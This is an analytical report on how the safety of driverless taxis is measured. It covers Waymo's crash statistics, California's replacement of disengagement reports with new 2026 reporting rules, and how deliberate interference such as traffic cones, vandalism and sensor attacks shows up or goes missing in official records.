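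The effect in national data is slightly less than double, because some crashes involve only one vehicle. In 2022, American police recorded 5.93 million crashes involving 10.53 million vehicles. Over 3.2 trillion miles, that is 1.9 crashes per million miles, or 3.3 crashed vehicles. RAND's calculation uses a benchmark of 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, which matches the crash rate, so it would be too strict a standard for Waymo's count.

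Counting injured people causes other problems. The federal reports give only the worst injury in each crash, so researchers cannot use them to calculate how many people are injured per mile. The rate would also fall as the fleet grew, even if each car crashed as often as before, because more crashes would involve two of the fleet's cars. The miles of both cars would be included, but the injured people would be counted only once.

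### How much three serious crashes can prove

The rate of 0.01 serious-injury or fatal crashes per million miles is based on very few crashes. Waymo's figures for individual cities imply two in San Francisco and one in Phoenix. Human drivers at the benchmark rate would have had about 58 over the same miles.

Waymo calculates its confidence intervals with an exact method based on the Poisson distribution, which describes the number of independent events that occur at a constant average rate. The upper limit is the average, μ, at which three or fewer crashes would occur only 2.5% of the time:

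e^(−μ) × (1 + μ + μ²/2 + μ³/6) = 0.025

This gives μ = 8.77. The lower limit, 0.62, is the average at which three or more crashes would occur 2.5% of the time. Dividing both limits by 271.3 gives a 95% interval of about 0.002 to 0.032 crashes per million miles. Even the upper limit is about 85% below the human benchmark.

Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the difference, and an error in the human benchmark would have to be very large to remove it. But the interval depends on a correct count of Waymo's serious crashes, and the counting rule could miss some. Waymo requests the police report only if its initial federal report alleges a serious or fatal injury, and it counts the crash only if the police agree. A crash first reported as causing a moderate injury would stay out of the count even if the police later called the injury serious. If Waymo has not yet obtained the police report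 it requested, the crash's status is unknown.

One missed crash would raise the rate by a third. But about 40 would have to be missing before the interval reached the human rate, and it is hard to believe that so many crashes this severe were missed. At 170 million miles, Waymo (2026) reported 92% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had, which again implies about three crashes. The next 100 million miles therefore seem to have added none, though some recent police reports may still be outstanding. Human drivers would have had about 20 over that distance.

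### The reanalysis at the insurance institute

A study by Teoh and colleagues is the most useful outside check so far, although it is a preprint that had not yet completed peer review. They began with 1,692 federal records of crashes from July 2021 to December 2024, covering Waymo and other companies. Many were duplicates. General Motors and its subsidiary Cruise both had to report Cruise's crashes, and a contractor that employed Waymo's test drivers filed its own reports. Removing the duplicates left 977 incidents. They then excluded those that happened off public roads, under manual control or without a real crash, and two with incomplete descriptions, which left 736.

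The three researchers then read the descriptions and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police, ignoring the car's expensive sensors and company name. They judged 80 crashes reportable and 79 possibly reportable, and used both groups. Only Waymo had published enough mileage data for a comparison. Its 64 driverless crashes amounted to a rate 68% lower than that of human drivers (confidence interval 60% to 75%). Its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower.

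The weakest part of this method is judging which crashes were reportable to police. Teoh and colleagues consider their count conservative because the records mention police involvement in only 68% of the crashes they called reportable. But the records also mention it in 16% of the much larger number they rejected. Across all companies, these percentages imply about 180 crashes with police involvement, compared with the 159 they accepted. This does not prove that the count is too low, since police may attend a minor bump because the car has no driver. Adding 16% of Waymo's rejected driverless crashes would raise its rate from 1.28 to about 2.3 per million miles, still 44% below the human rate.

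The results also vary between cities. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, based on two Waymo crashes.

Estimates of Waymo's safety advantage in San Francisco depend heavily on the human benchmark. Teoh and colleagues put the human rate of injury crashes there at 1.27 per million miles, whereas Waymo uses 6.71. The correction for unreported injuries explains some of the gap. Most of the rest probably arises because Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area and did not weight it by where Waymo's cars drove. They found that Waymo's injury-crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate, while Waymo's newer figures put it 90% lower. Waymo's weighting is better suited to a taxi service that works in the densest streets, but the disagreement is a good reason not to treat the 90%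 figure as precise.

Teoh and colleagues' benchmark may also favour Waymo because it does not fully account for road speed. Nearly half of the Waymo crashes they counted happened on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human crashes. They excluded freeways but lacked the mileage figures needed to match the remaining roads by speed. They also could not match the weather or the time of day.

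There were often too few crashes of a particular type for a reliable comparison with human drivers. In two-vehicle crashes, Waymo's cars rear-ended the other vehicle twice, a rate 91% below the human rate. The other vehicle rear-ended Waymo's car 13 times, a rate 40% below the human rate, but the confidence interval just included no difference. Waymo's cars had three crashes with cyclists, a rate 19% above the human benchmark, with a confidence interval from 62% below the benchmark to more than three times the benchmark. With a longer record, Waymo now reports 86% fewer injury crashes with cyclists than human drivers would have had.

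Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) describes the institute's study as independent. That description fits the researchers' judgements and their human benchmark, but Waymo supplied the mileage and wrote the reports of its own crashes. Nearly all the crash descriptions contained redactions, and some were fully redacted.

### Insurance claims and the question of fault

Researchers can also measure harm by counting insurance claims. Insurers pay claims for both human drivers and driverless cars, so researchers do not have to guess which crashes a person would have reported to the police. A study by Waymo and Swiss Re, a large reinsurer, covered 3.8 million driverless miles. According to Waymo's summary, property damage claims were 76% less frequent than for human drivers, and there were no bodily injury claims.

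A later study covered 25 million miles and found that Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than human drivers. It also compared Waymo with drivers of newer cars (model years 2018 to 2021) to see whether modern safety equipment explained the difference. The reductions were still 86% and 90%, so newer vehicles account for little of the effect. Waymo said the study was still under peer review.

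These studies, however, count claims by third parties rather than crashes, and third parties generally seek money from the driver or company they consider responsible. If a human driver runs into a stationary Waymo car, the crash counts in Waymo's crash rate but may not lead to a claim against Waymo. The claims data are therefore a better measure of the harm Waymo may have to pay for than of how often its cars are in crashes. Waymo also helped produce the data, so they are not an independent check on the company.

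The crash comparisons include crashes regardless of fault. Teoh and colleagues counted 64 driverless Waymo crashes and considered the Waymo car the main contributor in five and possibly in another five. The newsletter Understanding AI examined 45 of Waymo's most serious crashes in the months before August 2025. It judged that the one most clearly Waymo's fault was arguably a crash in Austin in which a front wheel came off, a mechanical failure unrelated to the driving software.

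Counting crashes regardless of fault makes sense for measuring overall safety, because a good driver also avoids other people's mistakes. But it makes the crash rate harder to interpret when people cause collisions on purpose, because someone who rams a taxi can add a crash to its record even if no driver, human or automated, could have avoided it.

### What the averages leave out

Waymo does not publish a separate result for deaths, although its serious-injury category includes them. It says that it has not driven far enough in its cities for a statistically significant comparison. This was clearly true of the period that Teoh and colleagues studied, when Waymo's driverless cars had no fatal crashes in about 50 million miles. Human drivers would have been in about 1.1 fatal crashes over that distance, and a fleet no safer than them would have had none about a third of the time. Over 271.3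 million miles, the same human rate gives about six fatal crashes, so Waymo could rule out that rate at 95% confidence only if its cars had been in one or none. RAND's calculation of the miles needed to prove a car safe leads to much the same conclusion.

The results also combine many versions of the software and hardware. Waymo replies that dividing the record would leave too few crashes in each part, and that recent miles are a growing share of the total. The first reason is becoming less convincing. Waymo's cars had driven about 220 million miles by the end of March (Waymo, 2026), so they drove roughly 51 million in the following three months. Human drivers would have had about 11 serious-injury crashes over that distance, enough for even one quarter to reveal a large improvement. The company could now publish separate results for recent periods, which would show a deterioration sooner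 than a lifetime average can.

The comparison excludes freeways because Waymo has driven relatively few miles on them. Waymo says it will report freeway results separately once it has driven enough miles there. Until then, its low crash rate on city streets is not evidence of how safely its cars drive at freeway speeds. The results also do not cover snowy conditions, because none of the cities gets much snow.

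Waymo's cars can also ask a person in a remote centre for help when they meet something unusual. Waymo says the cars are still autonomous and that an outside auditor has found its remote-assistance programme consistent with industry practice. Whether or not the cars count as autonomous, the crash rate comes from cars that had people available to help and a working connection to them. It doesn't measure how the same cars would perform if someone cut that connection.

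Another concern is that empty taxis leave fewer people to injure in a crash. About half of the driverless Waymo cars in Teoh and colleagues' 64 crashes had nobody inside. Waymo points out that its injury count includes people in other vehicles and on the street. It also reports 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag deployed in any vehicle, the same reduction as for injuries. Waymo's airbags deploy whether or not a seat is occupied, so empty cars probably explain only a small part of the difference.

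The objection that Waymo's own employees did the research is harder to dismiss, because the company also chose the method and provides the mileage. At least five of the six people who wrote the 2025 journal article work there. In its defence, Waymo cites peer review, the public data files and NHTSA's power to investigate inconsistent reports. These do safeguard the crash counts, but peer reviewers do not inspect the fleet's mileage records. Scanlon and colleagues, who also work for Waymo, recommend access for independent researchers and joint studies with outside partners. Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to require every company to report its mileage by month, location and mode of operation, which would also make it possible to judge Waymo's competitors. Cruise's driverless cars had 41 reportable or possibly reportable crashes before it stopped driverless operations in October 2023, but without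 its mileage nobody can tell whether its crash rate was higher than Waymo's.

### Hostile acts in the crash record

Some people deliberately interfere with driverless taxis. If this leads someone to hit a taxi while it is driving, and the collision causes an injury, the crash counts toward Waymo's injury rate like any other. The comparison classifies crashes by what collided, such as vehicles at an intersection or a car and a cyclist, and has no crash type for deliberate acts.

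The record therefore covers only the hostility that Waymo's cars happened to meet. It does limit how much harm that hostility has done so far, since attackers can have caused at most 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, the rate for all causes combined. But without a count of attempted attacks, nobody can tell whether attacks were rare or the cars withstood many of them.

The crash count would also exclude some successful attacks. Someone could make a taxi stop and block a street without causing a crash. Waymo leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, even if the car allegedly contributed, to match police statistics. If someone tricked a taxi into swerving and this caused two other vehicles to collide, Waymo's injury rate would not include the people hurt.

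Researchers could recover part of this information by rereading the federal reports and marking deliberate acts, much as Teoh and colleagues marked crashes that people would report to the police. They would face the same redactions and see only incidents that a company had to report. Waymo's video and sensor records could show many of the failed attempts, but the published files contain no count of them.

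The narrow confidence interval around Waymo's serious-injury rate also assumes that crashes are independent, but crashes caused by an attack on the cars' shared software would not be. If such an attack caused 55 serious crashes in one day, the rate for all 271.3 million miles would rise to the human benchmark.

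## California's disengagement reports and what replaced them

A crash rate is informative only after many miles, and during testing the person behind the wheel prevents some of the crashes that the software would have caused. From 2014, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) therefore also required companies to report disengagements, the moments when a test car switched from automated to manual control. The department dropped the requirement in April 2026, after companies persuaded it that the numbers were a poor measure of safety.

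The state legislature allowed testing with a driver in 2012. Since April 2018 the DMV has also issued permits for testing without a driver and for deployment, the stage at which a company may charge passengers. At the peak, 58 companies held a permit to test with a driver, and 36 still did by June 2026, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for a legislative hearing.

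The California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) reports that permit holders drove more than 9 million test miles from December 2024 to November 2025, the last full reporting year. According to the Assembly paper, 4.192 million of those miles were driverless. They need separate treatment because a driverless car has no safety driver to take over. If every disengagement happened with a driver in the seat, dividing the total by all 9 million miles would give only slightly more than half the actual rate for miles with a driver.

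Companies did not have to report disengagements that happened while driving under a deployment permit. Waymo, which has one, drove 61.5 million miles in California between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, an average of more than 22 million a year. By the time the reports were replaced, they probably left out most of the automated driving in the state.

### What counted as a disengagement

*Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, in the California Code of Regulations, defined a disengagement fairly narrowly. A company had to report a deactivation when a failure of the technology was detected, or when safe operation required the test driver to take immediate control. For driverless cars, it had to report a deactivation when safety required one. It did not have to report a driver switching to manual control to park at the end of a shift.

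The California DMV later described the same rule much more broadly. In its *Final Statement of Reasons* for the 2026 changes, it wrote that it had required companies to report "any deactivation of autonomous mode, including precautionary or routine interventions". Its February 2026 press release used a third wording, in which safety drivers took control because of a technology failure or "other concern".

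The text of the rule does not support the broadest version, at least for routine switches. Precautionary ones are harder to classify. If a van edges out of a side street and the test driver brakes, safe operation may have required the driver to step in, or the car may have been about to brake by itself. Companies could classify such cases differently without breaking the rule. If some companies reported as broadly as the DMV later described and others kept to the text, their disengagement rates can't be fairly compared. The DMV warned that it had not designed the reports for comparing companies.

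Apple (2017) complained about this inconsistency in a letter to the DMV and proposed counting only unexpected events in which the driver had to take control to prevent a crash or a traffic violation. Companies would not report drivers' discretionary decisions, software bugs that did not affect safety, or takeovers in places where they had trained drivers to take over, such as roadworks. If a car could not handle roadworks at all, its company would therefore have reported no disengagements there.

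Apple also opposed a proposal to make companies describe the incident that would have happened without the disengagement, because this required speculation. The rule in force in 2024 contains no such requirement. But Apple's own definition depends on the same speculation, since a company cannot say that a takeover prevented a crash without judging what the car would otherwise have done.

### Equal software, a tenfold difference

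Suppose two companies run identical software for 500,000 miles each on the same streets. Each fleet encounters 1,000 difficult situations, such as a cyclist swerving or a van edging out. The software would handle 990 of them correctly, but the car would crash in the other ten if nobody intervened.

Company A tells its test drivers to wait until the car is clearly making a mistake. They take over ten times, always just before a crash, so the company reports one disengagement per 50,000 miles. Company B tells its drivers to take over as soon as they feel uneasy. They do so 100 times, including all ten times it was necessary, and the company reports one per 5,000 miles.

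A statistical test would not reveal this problem. The 95% confidence interval is about 5 to 18 for A's count and 81 to 122 for B's, so an analyst could rule out chance and confidently conclude that A has the better car, when the difference actually comes from the instructions to the drivers. B is also running the safer test, because its drivers have time to spare, whereas A has a crash if its drivers react too late on one occasion in ten. A count of how often soldiers override an automated weapon would be just as ambiguous.

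A company could lower its published rate by choosing A's instructions, even though waiting longer puts other people on the road at more risk. It could also choose easier roads. If A moved half of its miles to roads with a tenth as many awkward moments, its disengagements would fall from 10 to 5.5 on average, or one per 91,000 miles, with the same software. Companies had to state the type of road for each disengagement but gave their mileage only as monthly totals for each car, so outsiders could not calculate separate rates for city streets and freeways. Companies did not have to report tests on private roads, in other states or in simulation, so they could run their hardest tests there without adding to the count.

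Reading "safe operation" narrowly was the easiest method, because it changed only the paperwork. It is hard to establish how many companies used any of these methods, because the reports did not have to include the instructions that test drivers received.

A company that kept its routes, instructions and counting rule fixed could still treat a fall in its disengagement rate from one year to the next as some evidence of progress. The public reports did not show whether a company had kept them fixed.

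### Pony.ai and Cruise

A good test of the disengagement rate is whether companies with low rates later had fewer crashes. California's data are poorly suited to this test, because companies stopped reporting disengagements once they deployed, and the DMV did not require mileage from deployed fleets until 2026. Cruise did not publish enough mileage data to calculate a crash rate, so analysts could check even a very low disengagement rate only against individual failures. Those failures suggest that a count of disengagements was the wrong measure of reliability.

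In October 2021 a test car belonging to Pony.ai, another developer, hit a centre divider and a traffic sign. According to an account quoted in the California State Assembly paper, the automated system shut itself off because a diagnostic program could mistake a harmless rounding difference for an error in the car's location. The car crashed within 2.5 seconds. The DMV took away the company's permit because of the crash, but an annual disengagement total or rate would count it the same as a cautious takeover beside a double-parked van.

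Cruise's problems appeared mainly in service. In August 2023, days after another state agency allowed it to run a commercial service around the clock, its cars blocked emergency responders and froze at intersections, and one collided with a fire engine. At the time, the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit, so it negotiated a voluntary 50% cut in the fleet.

Such stops had been a known problem in the city for months. In January 2023 San Francisco's transportation authority described a series of emergency calls about driverless cars that blocked traffic, apparently for minutes to hours. It thought the calls reflected only a fraction of the stops, since many happened late at night when few people were around. The DMV had no count of its own and learned of the stops from social media and the news.

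### The rules of April 2026

The DMV published draft rules in August 2024 and a formal proposal in April 2025. The proposal still included disengagements, and companies would have had to report them monthly, as Mondaq's *Californian Autonomous Vehicles Get a Revised Regulatory Load* explained. In December 2025 the department removed them from the text. The final rules, approved on 28 April 2026, require these reports instead:

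| Measure | What the company reports | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| System failure | A malfunction that prevents the automated system from reliably doing its part of the driving; in testing, only if the test driver takes over because of it | Testing with a driver, and deployment |
| Immobilisation | A driverless car stops in an active travel lane and cannot continue, so that someone must retrieve it or drive it, on the spot or remotely | Driverless testing, and deployment |
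| Hard braking | The car loses at least 3 m/s (6.7 mph) while braking at more than 5 m/s² for at least half a second, on a road with a speed limit of 35 mph or more | All testing |
| Miles travelled | Distance in automated mode | Testing and deployment |

The official name for the first measure is "dynamic driving task performance relevant system failure". Companies must also send the DMV their crash reports in the federal format, whichever permit they hold. Testing data are due monthly and deployment data quarterly, according to the California DMV's *DMV Opens 15-Day Public Comment Period on Autonomous Heavy- and Light-Duty Vehicles*, which introduced the December draft. For testing, companies must start reporting the new measures 120 days after the rules take effect. If the rules took effect on the day they were approved, this requirement started in late August 2026, and a full year of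 data will not exist before late August 2027.

Extending the reports to deployed fleets is the largest improvement, because those fleets do most of the driving. The department can also now respond to bad results by limiting a company's fleet size, area, speed, hours or weather conditions without taking away its permit.

### Fifty thousand miles per phase

The rules also set minimum test mileage. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company must complete 50,000 miles with a safety driver before driverless testing, and another 50,000 without one before deployment. For vehicles over 10,000 pounds, each phase requires 500,000 miles.

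The mileage required for each phase is very small for cars. San Francisco's county transportation authority (SFCTA, 2025) calculated that 100 cars driving 25 miles a day would complete each phase in 20 days. It also noted that traffic on the Bay Bridge covers more than 50,000 miles in one three-hour morning peak. A company that named the whole state as its operational design domain could meet the requirement by driving the length of California and back 30 times.

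Driving 50,000 miles without an injury crash would be weak evidence of safety. By the RAND calculation's method, a tester could then rule out, at 95% confidence, only rates above 60 injury crashes per million miles, about 16 times the human benchmark of 3.77 that Waymo uses. A fleet with ten times the benchmark rate would still have about a 15% chance of driving that far without an injury crash. The evidence is weaker still in the first phase, because a test driver is there to prevent crashes.

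SFCTA wanted at least a million miles under each permit. A million miles without an injury crash would rule out rates above 3 per million, which is just below the human benchmark. But even a fleet with Waymo's reported rate of 0.67 per million would have at least one injury crash in that distance about half the time. A regulator would need to require a longer distance or have a rule for judging the crashes that occur. SFCTA objected that the draft didn't set a required level of performance or define "unreasonable risk", the ground on which the DMV may refuse or revoke a permit.

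The minimum is easier to defend as a way to keep out companies that have barely tested. The previous rules did not require a sequence of phases. Companies must now also submit a description of their safety case, which has to cover cybersecurity among other subjects, and the DMV can ask outside experts to review it.

### The argument over dropping disengagements

Companies told the California DMV that disengagements, immobilisations and system failures capture similar situations, in which the automated system stops driving. They argued that disengagements had the weakest connection with safety of the three, because test drivers often take over for routine or discretionary reasons. The DMV had accepted this by December, in its *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text*, and it wrote in its final statement that the old reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights".

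This criticism is right about comparing companies, but it is a less convincing reason to stop collecting the data. SFCTA (2024) had asked the DMV to make companies report the category of each disengagement, which would have let analysts separate precautions from failures. In 2025 the authority still listed disengagement rates among the minimum measures of safety, along with rates of crashes, injuries, deaths and immobilisations. It also wanted the same data from testing and deployment, so that analysts could follow a company from one phase to the other. A state bill, AB 3061, would have required disengagement reports in both phases, but the governor vetoed it over its timetable.

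During an earlier revision of the rules, the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog had called the annual reports critical to understanding the state of the technology. The agency that manages San Francisco's streets and public transport asked the DMV to keep publishing them, with the location of each event, so that independent researchers could analyse trends (SFMTA, 2025).

By December, SFMTA was more concerned about the replacement. Its *Revised Proposed Amendments to the California Code of Regulations* (2025) did not necessarily oppose dropping disengagements, but it called the new definition of a system failure "entirely subjective" and perhaps worse than the old term. To see why, suppose that in each of the two imaginary fleets, four of the ten necessary takeovers follow a malfunction, such as a dead sensor, and in the other six, working software misjudges what a cyclist will do. If both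 companies report only malfunctions, each reports four. This removes the misleading tenfold difference, but it also omits six near-crashes per fleet that the old rule clearly covered.

The definition can also be read another way. It includes situations in which the system's performance is "degraded or inhibited", and a careful company could count a serious misjudgement as one of them. Another company could argue that its software was working as designed, and that the definition refers to failures that prevent reliable driving "on a sustained basis". There would then be a dispute over what counts as a malfunction, much like the earlier one over precautionary takeovers.

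The difference matters most for attacks. Someone can trick a car's cameras into misreading a scene without breaking anything, so the test driver's intervention might never appear in the data. If the company does report the event, it has to describe the cause using categories such as software, hardware, weather, loss of communication and the actions of other road users. No category is reserved for deliberate acts, so jamming could appear as an ordinary loss of communication.

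Hard braking avoids most of these arguments, because a computer can find it in the speed record without anyone having to judge why it happened. The DMV had set a 35 mph threshold for reporting it, to avoid collecting large numbers of harmless manoeuvres. But SFMTA pointed out that hardly any streets in San Francisco, apart from freeways, have a speed limit of 35 mph or more. There would probably be no reports of hard braking from the city with the most automated driving in California, although cars can kill pedestrians at lower speeds. SFMTA accepted that braking can reflect good driving as well as bad, and proposed including braking at any speed if it was connected with a possible collision with a pedestrian or another vulnerable road user.

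The mileage data repeat a weakness of the old reports, because they won't show researchers how far the cars drove in each area. Companies must give the location of each system failure, immobilisation and braking event to four decimal places of latitude and longitude, or within about 11 metres. SFMTA asked for mileage by county and large city to go with these locations, but the December draft did not include it, and the final statement of reasons describes only totals for each type of permit.

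### The San Francisco power cut

SFMTA's letter, dated 18 December 2025, also warned about the definition of an immobilisation. A car waiting for help from a remote assistant might block a street for 10, 20 or 30 minutes, and its operator could still maintain that the car was able to continue. Two days after the letter, a power cut put out traffic signals across San Francisco, and Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more.

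Emergency dispatchers called Waymo 31 times to have cars moved, and one dispatcher was on hold for 53 minutes. The mayor eventually contacted the company's chief executive personally. Waymo later updated its software to help the cars handle intersections without working signals.

The Assembly paper presents the power cut as an example of immobilisation, but it also reports that the cars eventually completed their trips and returned to their depot. A remote assistant only advises a car, which still drives itself. If a car resumed its trip after such advice, nobody had to retrieve or drive it, so the stop would not count under the adopted definition. It is therefore unclear how many of the 1,593 stops would have counted. A time limit, such as the two minutes used to count these stops, would have included them all.

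Before that evening, millions of ordinary miles had shown little about what the fleet would do when signals failed over a wide area. Nobody attacked the cars, but anyone who wanted to stop them could learn from the result. The new reports record whether an immobilisation involved several cars from the same company at the same time, which is useful because simultaneous stops are a sign of a shared weakness. The fields that the Assembly paper lists do not include whether someone caused the stop on purpose, as activists did in 2023 by placing traffic cones on cars.

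### The Cruise crash and the missing part of the video

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise car and fled. The Cruise car hit the pedestrian and stopped, then moved again and dragged the pedestrian 20 feet.

According to the Assembly paper, the DMV withdrew Cruise's permit after claims that the company had misrepresented the crash. Cruise had allegedly paused the video before it showed the dragging. The company never regained permission to drive without a human driver, and General Motors later stopped funding the taxi service.

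Someone who saw only the beginning of the video could reasonably conclude that a human driver had caused an almost unavoidable collision and that the automated car had responded correctly by stopping. The rest of the video shows the automated car moving with an injured person in its path, which was a separate and much more serious error. A table of crashes would list one crash with one injured pedestrian in either case, so its total would be correct even if the regulator had misunderstood the event.

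SFCTA concluded instead that serious defects can remain after millions of test miles. This is true, but more miles would not have solved the problem of disclosure. Rare and complicated failures need to be investigated individually, and the company that has the recordings, the software logs and the engineers who can interpret them also has the most to lose from a full account.

The 2026 rules give the DMV more power to request evidence. It can request further information about any incident on a public road, and it can act against a company that fails to respond. For traffic violations, it can request video and data on the car's speed, braking and steering. These powers help when the department knows something happened, but the company still selects and sends the files.

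Even some police evidence reaches the DMV through the company. Since January 2026, officers have been able to issue a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. The company must forward the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks it as urgent. The police do not have to send the DMV a copy, and according to the Assembly paper, it is unclear how they could check whether the company has forwarded the notice.

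SFMTA suggested using emergency services' records to check whether companies' immobilisation reports are complete. These records would miss stops that nobody called about, but companies could not edit them. During the power cut, for example, the city's dispatchers could have logged their 31 calls to Waymo without any data from the company.

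## Deliberate interference with driverless cars

In the summer of 2023, activists in San Francisco found that a driverless taxi would stop and stay put if someone placed a traffic cone on its bonnet. They had no access to its software, and nothing in the car had broken. Other people have since smashed driverless cars' windows, slashed their tyres and set them on fire. These acts are direct evidence of how the cars perform against people who want them to fail, but California's official reports omit many of them and do not identify the rest as deliberate. Laboratory researchers count attacks more carefully, but they usually measure whether one part of a car misreads its surroundings, not how often the car would crash.

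### The traffic cones of 2023

The activists belonged to Safe Street Rebel, a group that campaigns for cycling, walking and public transport. They opposed the expansion of Waymo's and Cruise's taxi services and explained their method in a video in early July (Taylor, 2023, *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis*). They wanted publicity. One organiser told NPR, in a report carried by KQED, that a cone on such an expensive car was "a funny image that could captivate people".

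Mission Local (2023) sent a reporter out with four of the protesters on the evening of 8 July, their fourth night out that week. They gathered with their bicycles at about 9:30 pm and reached their third and last target at 10:40. By September, Urban@UW's *Armed with Traffic Cones, Protestors Are Immobilizing Driverless Cars* (2023) put the total at dozens of incidents over a few months. According to KQED, the group also kept a catalogue of hundreds of near misses and blunders, but it covered the cars' own mistakes and didn't count the protests.

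The fleet sizes reported by LAist allow a rough estimate of the rate. Waymo had about 100 cars on the road at any time, and Cruise ran 300 at night before it halved its fleet that August. If "dozens" means 60 stops in 60 nights, and 400 cars were out each night, the rate was one stop per 400 car-nights.

This figure depends mostly on how many activists went out. Four people on bicycles can reach only a few cars in an evening, while 400 could have stopped the whole fleet in one night, even with the same software. The published accounts do not give the share of attempts that failed, which is needed to judge how well the cars resisted. Neither company answered NPR's questions about why cones disable its cars.

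### Whether a coned car counts

Placing a cone on a driverless car's bonnet injures nobody and usually damages nothing, so the resulting stop does not belong in a crash report. The California State Assembly paper describes cone stops as immobilisations "intentionally caused by activists". They may fit better in the immobilisation reports that California introduced in 2026, but California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* counts a stop only if the car cannot continue and someone must retrieve it or drive it.

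Accounts differ on whether this was true of the coned cars. Urban@UW describes a car that stays frozen until someone removes the cone. If the car then drives away by itself, the company probably has nothing to report, because nobody has retrieved or driven it. KSL TV's *San Francisco activists use orange cones to thwart robotaxis* describes cars that were stuck until a technician came to reset them. Such a stop would count if the technician had to drive the car away, but probably not if the car drove itself after the reset. Both accounts may be accurate for different companies or software versions, in which case the same act would appear in one company's record but not the other's.

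In its reasons for the final rule, the California DMV explained that "manual intervention" covers a person driving the car or, if the car has no manual controls, support from a remote driver, so lifting off a cone does not count. But the rule's list of possible remedies also includes a command from a remote assistant and "other actions taken". Depending on how cautious it is, a company could use these options to report a car stopped by a cone or rely on the definition to leave it out.

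Researchers would struggle to find even the cone stops that companies did report, because California DMV's *Vehicle Immobilizations Reporting Template* has no code for a deliberate act. It has codes for cars that block emergency vehicles, stop on rail tracks, interfere with an active emergency or stop together with others. The form also has a narrative column, but companies are required to describe the event there only if no other code applies. If a car stopped by a cone blocked a fire engine, the company could enter the code for blocking an emergency vehicle and never mention the cone.

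The code for incidents involving several cars applies only when they block a lane within 50 metres of each other. If someone stopped a company's cars all over the city at once, the stoppages would be reported separately, and an analyst would have to notice that the reports had the same time. An analyst could not do this for privately owned cars, because manufacturers may leave out the time, the place and the vehicle's identification number.

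Opponents of a company can also make its record look worse, because the reports do not separate stops caused deliberately from breakdowns. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a company applying to start a commercial service to submit a summary of its immobilisations over the previous 12 months. Activists who disabled the company's test cars badly enough that someone had to retrieve them would add to the immobilisations in that summary. The DMV can ask for more information, but would first have to suspect that the stops were deliberate.

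### Vandalism, arson and a trapped passenger

In August 2025, San Francisco prosecutors charged a man with four counts of vandalism against Waymo cars in one district. Three of the counts alleged damage of more than $400, according to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Man Charged in Connection with Multiple Vandalism Incidents of Waymo Vehicles* (2025). DM News' *Waymo Driverless Taxis Face Wave of Vandalism in US Cities*, a less dependable source, adds that the alleged acts included damaging sensors and stamping on the windscreen of a taxi with a passenger inside. Waymo said its passengers were unharmed.

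DM News also reports that another vandal slashed the tyres of 17 Waymo cars in the city. Without that one person the count would have been zero, and a single attacker is very weak evidence of how many attackers there will be next year. A 95% interval of about 10 to 27 for the expected number of cars damaged in a similar period would be justified only if the 17 were independent events.

Attacks also cluster in time and place. In June 2025, during protests against immigration raids in Los Angeles, people vandalised Waymo cars and set some on fire. Waymo had passed 10 million paid rides only days before, according to Fortune (2025), but almost none of those rides had gone through a riot. Dividing the number of burned cars by all of Waymo's rides would therefore give a tiny rate that is a poor measure of the danger to a taxi on those streets on those days.

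A company can reduce the number of cars it loses in a riot by keeping them away. A 2024 California law also lets emergency officials tell a company to keep its fleet out of an area. If fewer cars burned in the next riot, that might be because fewer were nearby, so an analyst would need to know how many cars remained in the area and for how long.

The AI Incident Database (2026), a public collection of incidents involving AI, lists a case from 9 May 2026 in which vandals smashed a Waymo taxi stopped at a traffic light in San Francisco, with a rider trapped inside. The entry relies on one newspaper article, and the database probably omits attacks that no journalist covered.

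Here is how the main kinds of interference would probably fare under California's 2026 rules:

| Event | Crash report | Immobilisation report |
|---|---|---|
| Someone puts a cone on the car, and it drives on once the cone is gone | No | Probably not |
| A technician has to drive the coned car away | No | Yes, if it stopped in an active travel lane |
| Someone stands in front of the car for ten minutes and then leaves | No, unless the car touches the person | No |
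| Vandals smash the windows at a red light, and the car then drives on | Depends on whether the company treats the blows as a crash | No |
| Someone slashes the tyres of a parked car | Doubtful | No |
| Someone sets fire to the car in an active travel lane | Doubtful | Yes, because someone must retrieve it |

The attack on the car in the fourth row could appear in neither set of reports, even if it terrified a passenger inside. A burned car would probably appear only as an immobilisation that ended with a tow.

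Much depends on how consistently companies report the doubtful cases. The Frisc found that Waymo had told the DMV about hitting a raccoon and running over a vacuum cleaner, but not about a six-car crash in January 2025 that killed a person in another car and damaged a Waymo. This may be partly because California did not then require crash reports for cars operating under a deployment permit. It does now, but companies still have to decide whether an attack on a car, such as with a hammer, counts as a crash.

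### Altered signs and four commercial cars

Researchers have also tried to mislead driverless cars without touching them. They have altered traffic signs so that a camera fails to recognise them, and they have sent false returns to lidar, the laser sensor that measures distances. Others have imitated the satellite signals that a receiver uses to work out its position. Armies also jam these signals in war. Many of these experiments can show only that a sensor or a recognition program has a weakness.

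Earlier studies of attacks on traffic sign recognition mostly tested academic programs rather than the systems in cars that people buy. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) found only two earlier studies that had tried such attacks on a commercial car, each on one car model. They tested four models from 2023 and 2024, all from brands among the 15 best-selling in the United States, and presented their study at a security conference in 2025.

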